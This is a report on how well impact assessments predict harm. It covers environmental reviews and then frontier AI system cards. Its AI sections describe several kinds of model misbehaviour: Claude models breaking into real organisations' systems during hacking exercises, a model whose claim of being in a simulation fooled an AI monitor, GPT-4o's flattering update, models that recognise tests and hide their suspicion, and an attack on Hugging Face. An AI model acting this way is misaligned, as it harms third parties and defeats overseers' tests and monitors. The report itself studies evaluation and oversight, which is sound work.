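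| Result | Designers ignore the warnings | Designers fit bigger drains at 16 schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given, homes flood | 15 | 3 |
| Warning given, no flood | 5 | 17 |
| Scheme cleared, homes flood | 5 | 5 |
| Scheme cleared, no flood | 75 | 75 |
| All floods | 20 | 8 |

The warnings prevented 12 of the 20 floods. An auditor who looked only at the results would find that 15% of the warnings came true, though 75% would have if nobody had acted on them. The auditor would count 17 false alarms instead of 5, and the assessor would seem to have foreseen only 3 of the 8 floods that happened. All her scores would have fallen because the designers acted on her warnings.

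A false alarm therefore doesn't prove that a forecast was wrong. As with the quarry's water sprays, the auditor has to check that the bigger drains are there and that similar roads without them flood. If nobody changed anything, the warnings about the 17 dry schemes were wrong.

This argument doesn't apply to missed harms. People don't fit bigger drains in response to an all-clear, so the same five cleared schemes flood homes in both columns. The rate of harm among cleared projects, here 5 in 80, stays the same however well people respond to warnings, which makes it a fairer test than the share of warnings that came true. Among the American mines with a reassuring forecast for surface water and a known outcome, the rate was 11 in 18.

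The mines might have polluted even more without those assessments, since a leaking liner is usually better than none. Showing this would require evidence that assessments change what developers build, and the forecasts would still have been wrong.

### How often assessments change projects

Most of the evidence comes from asking people who took part. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 12 studies of what EIA had achieved, nine of them British or Dutch. In Britain, developers changed the design in about half to two-thirds of cases. In one large Dutch survey, the assessment led to design changes in 52% of plans and projects. The review describes the changes mostly as "fine tuning" of designs and safeguards. In one British study, developers made minor changes to 47% of the projects and major changes to 11%.

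Approval decisions changed much less often than designs. For *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, Wood and Jones (1997) examined documents and interviewed participants in 40 British cases. They concluded that assessment had "a gradual rather than a revolutionary effect". According to Cashmore and colleagues, the planning officers who advised on these projects thought that only one decision (3%) would have gone the other way without an assessment. The officers thought assessment had made no difference to 47% of the decisions. In the other half, they thought it had given them more information or helped them set conditions without changing the decision.

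The measured size of the effect depends on how researchers look for it. Two Dutch ministries studied ten assessments in 1994. The project documents showed an effect on the approval decision in two cases. The number rose to four when the researchers also reconstructed what had happened, and to six when they relied on what the people involved believed. Wood and Jones found a similar discrepancy in Britain. When officers said that the assessment had more than a marginal influence, their summary reports on the projects didn't reflect it.

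Participants also have reasons to exaggerate. In the largest international survey in the review, 170 of the 324 respondents belonged to the International Association for Impact Assessment. More than half said that assessment always or often prevented damage. Cashmore and colleagues quote another researcher, Emmelin, who asked of findings of this kind, "What else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" Even in this survey, only 18% said that assessment always or often avoided irreversible changes.

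None of the 12 studies compared similar projects with and without an assessment, and designers change their plans for many reasons, such as cost or a new client. If 60% of assessed projects changed and 45% of unassessed ones did too, the assessment would account for only 15 percentage points. Some changes may also undo the benefit of an assessment. Cashmore and colleagues cite a British finding that in half of cases developers changed the design after publishing the assessment, which could make the promised safeguards obsolete.

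The newest American figures are higher, but they rely on agencies' own accounts of why they changed their plans. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statements from 22 years. Public comments led the agency to alter its decision substantively in 62% of cases and its safeguards in 42%. Agencies chose a new preferred plan much less often, in 11% or 20% of cases (the paper gives both figures). An agency may credit the public for a change it made to save money. Still, people can only object to a plan they know about, so some of these changes probably depended on the agency publishing a draft.

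Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, found much less change. They used software to sort the sentences in the impact statements for 27 California water and energy projects into seven topics, such as water, habitat and climate change. The share of text on each topic hardly changed between the draft and the final version, even after public comment. The two studies' results may be compatible, because an agency could move a pipeline a mile away from a river and still spend the same share of its pages on water. Neither study can detect changes that designers made before the draft came out, when changes are cheapest.

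Ulibarri and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Hansen (not the Hansen who surveyed data protection staff), which found that the impact statement itself had little influence on agencies' decisions, but the working group formed to prepare it did. The process view predicts this kind of benefit, and an audit of forecasts would not detect it.

### Withdrawn projects and missing follow-up

Withdrawing a project would prevent more harm than fine-tuning it, because withdrawal also prevents the harms that the assessor overlooked. *The Environmental Impact Assessment of Sanitation Projects in Chile* (Rodríguez-Luna, Alcalá and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,336 sewage and other sanitation projects that entered the Chilean system between 1994 and 2019. Officials rejected 4.2% of them, and developers withdrew 15.4%. If even a third of the withdrawals were a response to the assessment, it stopped more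 projects through withdrawal than through rejection. But the figures don't show why developers withdrew. Some may have run out of money, and others may have corrected the paperwork and applied again.

Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that an effective assessment system deters developers from proposing obviously harmful schemes, but they admit that this effect would be extremely difficult to measure. A developer who drops an idea at the first meeting leaves no file for researchers to count. Assessment could therefore have more influence than the surveys suggest, though nobody can say how much more.

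Monitoring is the weakest of the three responses in practice. Retief and colleagues reviewed the literature on EIA in 2026 and listed poor follow-up, limited public engagement and political interference as weaknesses, and legal frameworks and mature institutions as strengths. This means that most countries now have the laws and institutions to produce assessments but do much less to learn whether the assessments worked. Muspitasari cites a 2007 study of 376 Dutch projects that the law required to carry out follow-up. Only 16%, about 60, had done so. Her own interviews in the Netherlands, Iceland and Denmark suggest that follow-up remains uncommon, except for projects with large impacts or great uncertainty.

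### Publishing results can change conduct

There is better evidence that people behave differently when others can see their record. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an American financial reform law, requires listed companies that own mines to include injuries and safety citations in their reports to investors. They must also make a separate filing whenever inspectors issue an imminent-danger order. The mines already had to report this information to the federal mine safety agency, which put it on its website, so the law changed only where the information appeared.

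Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes how Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. The rule led to about 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries. Operators report injuries themselves, so part of the drop in injuries could come from operators hiding them. But government inspectors issue the citations, which fell by nearly as much.

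Investors probably caused the change. When a company reported an imminent danger order in a filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. The safer mines became 0.9% less productive, which suggests that improving safety lowered productivity.

This design is much stronger than the interviews about EIA because it has a comparison group. But the mines were reporting past injuries at each site, not forecasts. A company can improve an injury count only by having fewer injuries or hiding some, whereas it can meet a duty to warn investors about AI by copying a sentence from a competitor. The result supports publishing what happened after approval, but it gives less reason to expect much from publishing forecasts alone.

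The *Gender Shades* audit of face-analysis software had a similar effect. It tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women, and it named the companies. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

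Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out, and found error rates for darker-skinned women as high as 31%. A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that this comparison doesn't prove the audit caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse start. The three audited companies may also have already been planning new versions. But coincidence is less likely because all three improved most on the group for which the audit had found the highest error rates.

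A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), found that companies with a history of public audits had smaller gaps between groups than companies without one. But Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task on which they had already faced public criticism. The paper warns that outside audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. It also mentions transgender Uber drivers who couldn't start work because faulty facial analysis had locked them out of their accounts. A company could do very well on the published test and still lock these drivers out. Publicity seems to reduce the harms that somebody measures, but there is little sign so far that it reduces other harms.

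### When a wrong all-clear causes harm

An assessment can also increase harm by leading officials to approve a harmful project that they would otherwise have refused. In the example of the 100 road schemes, the council might have given in to objectors and refused 10 of the 80 cleared schemes if there had been no assessment. If two of those 10 went on to flood homes, there would have been 18 floods without the assessor instead of 20, so her work would have prevented 10 floods rather than 12. If the designers had also ignored her warnings, the assessment would have added two floods and prevented none.

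How often a wrong forecast helps a harmful project win approval depends on what the approval requires. At the American mines, approval generally depended on a reassuring forecast, so a wrong one helped a polluting mine to open. The British planning officers thought that an assessment had almost never decided the outcome. If they were right, a wrong all-clear or an accurate warning seldom changed the decision in those cases.

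An assessment that finds no risk can also make people less watchful, for example when nobody searches for dead bats at a wind farm because the survey found no risk to them. It can also help officials justify a decision they have already made. In its study of how well NEPA works, the Council on Environmental Quality found that agencies sometimes consulted others only after they had effectively decided. An assessment written at that point is too late to change the design, but the agency can still cite it against objectors.

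### What assessments cost

The main drawback of assessments is delay, which harms some of the people and places they are meant to protect. The Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* gives the example of Cape Wind, a planned offshore wind farm in Massachusetts. The developer won 31 of 32 lawsuits, but after six years in court the investors gave up and the utilities cancelled their contracts to buy the power. The developer lost $100 million of his own money after 16 years of work. If the region burned more gas as a result, the review process caused extra pollution that no impact statement had to forecast.

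Cases like this seem to be rare. Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions from 13 years and found that one NEPA decision in 450 went to court. That figure includes many small decisions, so the rate for large projects is surely higher. According to Inside EPA's *RFF Findings Show Minimal NEPA Delays, Urging Broader Permitting Update* (2025), the think tank Resources for the Future found that NEPA was a minimal hurdle for renewable energy projects.

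Agencies also usually win in court. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that the federal appeals courts issued 32 substantive NEPA decisions in 2025, of which agencies won 22, lost three and had mixed results in six. But Cape Wind's developer won nearly every case too, and the delay still ended the project. A typical review may be cheap, but fear of an exceptionally costly one may still change what developers propose and how agencies write. The Council's study found that agencies aimed for "litigation-proof" documents, which added time and cost but not necessarily quality. For the 27 California projects, the median final statement was 520 pages long, excluding appendices.

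The Dutch survey, which tried to weigh the benefits against these costs, found a large net benefit in 14% of 98 projects, a reasonable one in 26%, a small one in 30% and none in the remaining 30%. These are opinions about Dutch projects of the 1990s. They suggest that most assessments were worth something to the people involved, though many were not worth much.

### The American cutbacks

The United States has recently narrowed its reviews and given agencies less time to complete them. As of August 2026, an agency has two years to finish an impact statement, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex (Clean Air Task Force, 2026). It has one year to finish an environmental assessment, the shorter study for actions that are unlikely to have significant effects or whose significance is unknown.

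The Supreme Court's ruling on the Utah railway narrowed what the reviews cover. Dobkin (2025) reads it as limiting them to effects within the agency's regulatory authority, and expects lawsuits to continue but rely more on state and local laws. In 2025 agencies also rewrote their own procedures. Opponents wrote in a letter published by Earthjustice that 16 agencies did this at once and gave the public 30 days to comment on several hundred pages. The Coalition to Protect America's National Parks (2025) objected that the changes affected which projects need a review and whether the public can comment on them.

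The House then went further, passing the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten environmental reviews, by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate*, 2025). Permitting reform stalled in the Senate during 2026, partly over how far to limit the courts. Breakthrough Journal's *The Fall of Permitting Reform* argued that the SPEED Act would in practice stop courts from blocking projects, and that senators would not accept this. President Trump signed a bipartisan permitting law in December 2026, CBS News reported.

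Supporters of these changes can point to the 520-page statements, because much of that text probably did little for the environment. A shorter document with a few clear forecasts could be more useful and easier to check. The cuts to public comment are harder to defend, because Stava and colleagues found that comments were the reason agencies most often gave for changing a plan. Residents and other agencies also sometimes know about harms that the assessor has missed.

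Deadlines could also lead to more lawsuits. Ruple and Race found that the longer an agency spent on an impact statement, the less likely anyone was to challenge it in court. This is surprising, because disputed projects tend to take longer and to attract lawsuits. If agencies used the extra time to answer objections, those that hurry may lose the time they saved to litigation.

The new procedures could supply the comparison that research on EIA lacks. If some agencies keep publishing drafts for comment and others stop, researchers could compare how often each group changes its projects before approval. A few years later, they could compare the damage from similar projects in the two groups, including damage that neither group had forecast.

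## Frontier models: forecasts before release and events after it

Developers of frontier models test each new model for particular dangers before releasing it, so their forecasts are more specific than the warnings in securities filings. The study of 1,901 incidents provides little evidence about these forecasts because it covered only listed companies. The evidence comes instead from a few well-documented failures, one laboratory trial, and one large study that compared predicted with measured rates of bad behaviour.

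### From tests to a risk rating

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, says that companies base important release decisions on these assessments. It also calls forecasting AI's effects on society "very challenging".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 shows how one company assesses its models before release. The two products share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with filters that block dangerous requests. It gave Mythos 5, without the relevant filters, only to vetted partners.

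Testers examine dangerous capabilities, meaning what a determined person could do with the model if nothing stopped them. Many of these tests use a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In one trial, seven chemists worked on a new chemical weapon with the model and three others with only the internet, and outside experts graded the results.

Testers also examine the model's behavior, such as whether it deceives people, ignores limits or does damage that nobody asked for. An automated auditor puts the model in situations that might lead it to misbehave, and researchers read samples of the transcripts. Anthropic also monitors the model while its staff use it before release. People test the safeguards separately by trying to get past the filters. In one set of hacking tasks, Fable 5's filters intervened in 407 of 410 attempts.

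Anthropic assigns a rating by comparing the results with thresholds it has set in advance. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment, and a company official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement.

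| Danger | What Anthropic concluded about the model | Risk or protection with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Treated as past the lower threshold | Risk "low but still not negligible" |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Below the higher threshold, but less clearly than earlier models | Risk low, but higher than for any earlier model |
| Cyberattacks | In the lower of two tiers | Filters extremely difficult to break, though not impossible |
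| The model's own harmful actions | Sometimes reckless in pursuing a user's task | Risk "very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |

Researchers can test the middle column with trials. The last column is harder to test because "low" and "very low" come with no probability or time period. For 16 days after publication, the summary at the front of the system card listed the risk from the model's own actions as "low", while a later chapter listed it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary, but no event could have shown which rating was the better forecast.

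Anthropic may also spend less effort deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold if it already has safeguards against the danger that threshold covers. This saves time, but the forecast then depends more on the safeguards, as forecasts did at the American mines.

### The laws behind the assessments

Developers began these assessments voluntarily, and some laws now require them. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess, in particular, the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They send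 the assessment to the Commission's AI Office.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their method for assessing catastrophic risks, and a summary of the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

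The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes harms that affect thousands of people in separate incidents. The law also doesn't require developers to compare their assessments with what later happened.

### Security exercises that reached real systems

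Anthropic regularly tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which the model must break into a practice machine and find hidden text. An outside firm built some of these exercises. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In four incidents, Claude models entered real organisations' systems while looking for the hidden text.

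Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the company's first account of the incidents. Anthropic began looking for them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar case in July 2026. It found three in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. In August it found another, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

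Anthropic therefore had some of the evidence in its files when it published the Mythos 5 system card in June. The card's forecast can be compared with the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

Anthropic foresaw the kind of harm but underestimated how severe it could be. It wrote in the system card that the model would "occasionally take reckless or destructive actions" to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Claude Opus 4.8, and that it sometimes probed the limits of its test environment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concluded that the behaviour was more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, and that its testing before release had not warned of it. That testing had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs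 of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area.

The "very low" rating may still be right. It concerned significantly harmful outcomes, and the underlying definition refers to actions that raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Nothing of that kind happened. The incidents also occurred during testing, with the public version's filters switched off. Anthropic found that those filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Even so, a reader of the card would hardly have expected a model to spend hours attacking strangers' computers.

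Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its overall behaviour. After the incidents, the company rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, against 39% for Opus 4.8. Nobody had thought of such a test earlier, though it was possible and would have shown the difference between the two models.

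Even this test can't measure the rate of harm in real use, because its automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. The ranking of models also depends on the test. In a related set of coding tasks that the model could complete only by crossing a boundary, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. In the security exercise, Sonnet 4.6 caused severe harm in only 27% of runs.

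The tests before release may also have affected which version of the model the public got. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks where the trainers rewarded it only for stopping. The version without this practice did slightly worse in the company's tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls that a mistake and thinks leaving out the practice probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct.

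Monitoring had a similar weakness. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Establishing what had happened also took time. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had explained away signs that its surroundings were real. An auditor who relied on the July account would have judged the system card more favorably.

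### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why checks before release did not stop a sycophantic model update. The automated tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

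The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Similarly, the Canadian border agency set up a contact form for wrongly quarantined travellers but did not test for the error.

The user trial was probably worse than no evidence on whether the model was too flattering. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a more flattering model can score better with users, and their approval was part of the evidence that nothing was wrong. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and thinks they probably made the problem worse.

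OpenAI published no forecast for this change. It writes system cards for big launches, and it expected this change to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance. As with Canada's visa tools, deciding which changes need a full assessment mattered more than what the assessment contained.

Users exposed ChatGPT's flattery within days. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes posts showing ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking their medication or endorsing conspiracy theories. It argues that developers struggle to foresee such failures because people use these systems in so many ways. But flattery is unusually easy to notice, affects almost everyone and gives people funny examples to post. A fault that harms a small group in private may not attract the same attention. The intrusions during Anthropic's security exercises,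 which no user saw, went unnoticed for months.

### Emotional and mental-health harms

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI had presented it as safe, especially for children. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Even a court ruling for the states would not show how often such harm occurs.

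By May 2025, OpenAI was already assessing part of this danger by testing how its models answered questions about suicide and health. But the tests that could stop a release were aimed mostly at malicious users, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Testing a model's answers can show whether it responds sensibly to a question about self-harm, but is much less likely to reveal what happens to a lonely person who talks to the model every evening for three months.

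OpenAI has said that it saw much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, but there were public signs of such use. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support seemed to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers found that anyone following the forum could have seen the change almost as it happened. The posts can't show how many users were using ChatGPT this way or whether it harmed them, but an assessor could have used them to decide what to test.

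Anthropic's June 2026 assessment includes tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Anthropic reported that the new model had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with this largely by changing the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app, and planned to work on the underlying model later.

This forecast depends on a safeguard that covers only some users. Another company can build its own app on the same model, and its users are protected only if that company also writes suitable instructions. The system card gives test scores for these harms, but its risk thresholds concern dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and large influence campaigns. No one therefore has to rate the mental-health risk "low" or "high", so there is no overall rating to compare with the states' allegations.

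### Were the biological warnings false alarms?

In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make biological or chemical weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) later reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

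This is the best available evidence that the models of that time gave novices little practical help, and it counts against any confident prediction that they would help much. It doesn't refute Anthropic's position, which was only that the company could not rule out the danger. A company that adds protections while it waits for better evidence will sometimes protect against a danger that turns out to be small.

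A trial of this size can also miss a real effect. Suppose each half has about 76 people, and 5 succeed without AI and 10 with it. The success rate has doubled, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance, so the researchers would report no significant difference. The result makes a very large effect unlikely but leaves a modest one possible.

The laboratory result raises doubts about written tests. Many assessments before release test whether a model can answer hard questions or improve a written plan, but a novice with an excellent plan can still contaminate the samples. Assessors who relied only on written tests would probably overestimate how much a model helps beginners.

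The evidence on Mythos 5 is stronger, but much of it also comes from written exercises. In one, pairs, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Anthropic reports that two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. The pairs had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Nobody tested the designs on plants. The exercise also used trained biologists, so its result and the novice trial's could both be right.

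The absence of a biological attack with a chatbot's help doesn't show whether the forecasts were right either, since such attacks were very rare before AI and the models' filters may have prevented some. People have tried to misuse the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. No developer can let people misuse an unfiltered model to test a forecast, so the nearest substitute is a controlled trial with harmless tasks.

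### Whether test results predict real use

The case studies can't show how often assessors are right, because that requires many forecasts and a measured outcome for each. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing these for frontier models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI and used its private data, about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

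The researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model used. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader checks the model's replies to users.

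The team compared the replay method with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the standard test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. On the same types of behaviour, the replay method was right 92% of the time. Across all the types it tracked, including some the standard test doesn't cover, it was right 84% of the time.

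The replay method also forecast the actual rates, usually to within a factor of two to five. If it forecast 10 bad replies in 100,000, the real number would usually be between 2 and 50. These forecasts are rough, but they are precise enough to distinguish common faults from rare ones, and they can be tested against later data.

For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They also tried a simple forecast, which assumed that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model.

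| Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 compared with | Kinds of behaviour where the replay forecast was closer |
|---|---|
| The standard test | 6 of 9 |
| The lazy forecast, all behaviours | 11 of 20 |
| The lazy forecast, rate changed by 1.5 times or more | 8 of 11 |
| The lazy forecast, rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |

Overall, the replay method did not beat a forecast of "no change" on the measure the team had chosen in advance. But such a forecast is bound to be nearly right when little has changed, and assessors are needed mainly when a new model differs from the last one. In those cases, the replay method did better, though on only 11 kinds of behaviour.

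The largest forecasting error concerned GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product, and they have since changed the software they think was mainly responsible. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

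The agreement between forecast and outcome may also overstate the method's accuracy, because the same grader measured both. If the grader can't recognise a certain kind of harm, the forecast and the outcome will both be close to zero and will match. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the company's coding product, so its results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

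Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which one would behave better.

### When a model suspects a test

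A test is a poor forecast if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every standard test, the copy labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Many tests were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question. Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones.

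That experiment measured whether a model can spot a test when asked, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. But models also raise the possibility without being asked. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% of cases in one group of conduct tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested, both in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in tests where users try to trick the model into breaking its rules. This is reassuring only to the extent that the model writes down its suspicions. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and found signs that the model suspected it was being tested but had not said so.

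In the security exercises, Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation and took actions that it had described as unacceptable if the internet were real. Researchers usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better during a test than in real use. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

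### Harms too rare for tests to find

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare harm. Suppose a model causes a certain harm in 3 of every 10,000 uses. Each test then has a 0.9997 chance of showing no harm, so the chance that 10,000 tests all show none is 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests therefore can't rule out a rate of about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 100 million uses, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful events.

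In general, a run of tests without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about three divided by the number of tests. To reduce the possible harm from 30,000 events to 30, the developer would need 10 million tests without a failure. Few companies could have people read that many transcripts, and AI graders make mistakes.

Anthropic's incidents show how testing a large sample can still miss rare harms. Its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A perfect check of 10,000 of those runs, picked at random, would have had about a 65% chance of finding none of the six. This is only an illustration, because the harm depended on a particular mistake in the set-up, so the runs were not equally risky.

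Developers partly get around the problem by writing difficult prompts and hiring people to attack the model. These tests can reveal that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. Williams and colleagues suggest testing a larger share of risky conversations than occurs in real use, then adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for the difference. Suppose that 1% of conversations touch on suicide and that a failure happens only in those. If a developer tests 10,000 of them and finds no failures, the highest plausible rate across all conversations falls to 3 in a million, or 300 failures in 100 million conversations.

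The correction works only if the developer knows where the failure can occur. A model might also encourage someone to stop taking their medication in a conversation that began with a recipe, and the sample would not include that conversation.

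## What the record implies for assessing frontier models

The largest comparison of forecasts and outcomes for frontier models covers one company's chat product. Advice on assessing these models therefore has to be based on the longer records for mines, wind farms and government software, which is reasonable only to the extent that those cases resemble frontier models.

### How far the comparison holds

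Frontier developers face much the same incentives as mining companies. American agencies generally couldn't approve a mine without a forecast that water quality would be acceptable, and the company often supplied much of that forecast. A frontier developer has even more control, because it runs the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether to release the model. Both kinds of forecast also assume that safeguards will work, such as liners for mines and filters for models.

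But a model is easier to fix than a mine. OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made its model flatter users within days of releasing it. A developer can therefore tolerate some wrong forecasts about harms that build up slowly and that it can reverse, but not about a model that people have already downloaded. Models are also easier to monitor, as OpenAI's researchers showed by checking their forecasts against real conversations.

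These advantages don't apply to the gravest dangers. Kuipers and colleagues learned how safeguards fail at mines because they had 25 mines and many failures to study. If no one plans a biological attack with a chatbot, assessors won't be able to tell from that record whether the right forecast was 1% or 0.01%.

Models also change faster than auditors can review them. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had described those risks in August, for the models it had on 15 July. Sixteen weeks had passed, which is quick for an audit but long enough for a developer to have newer models. An old model's results are still useful if the developer assesses the next one with the same methods.

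Assessing a model only at release may also be too late. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The 61% failure rate among reassuring mine forecasts therefore can't be used to estimate how many system cards will prove wrong. The causes of those failures are more useful, because AI developers have similar reasons to be optimistic about their safeguards.

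### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Many environmental forecasts were too vague to check, and ratings such as "low" and "very low" for frontier models have the same weakness.

An assessor can avoid this by writing down what would make the forecast wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that every question about AI harm should specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count and over what period. An assessor could specify the same four things in a forecast and add a probability.

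As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer worries that its new chatbot will sometimes encourage people to stop taking prescribed medication. The assessor writes that there is an 80% chance of fewer than 5 confirmed cases per million conversations in the first 90 days, rather than just "low risk". After 90 days, software searches a random sample of a million conversations, people check the ones it flags, and they confirm 12 cases. If the true rate were 5 per million, a sample of that size would contain 12 or more cases less than 1% of the time, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the extra cases.

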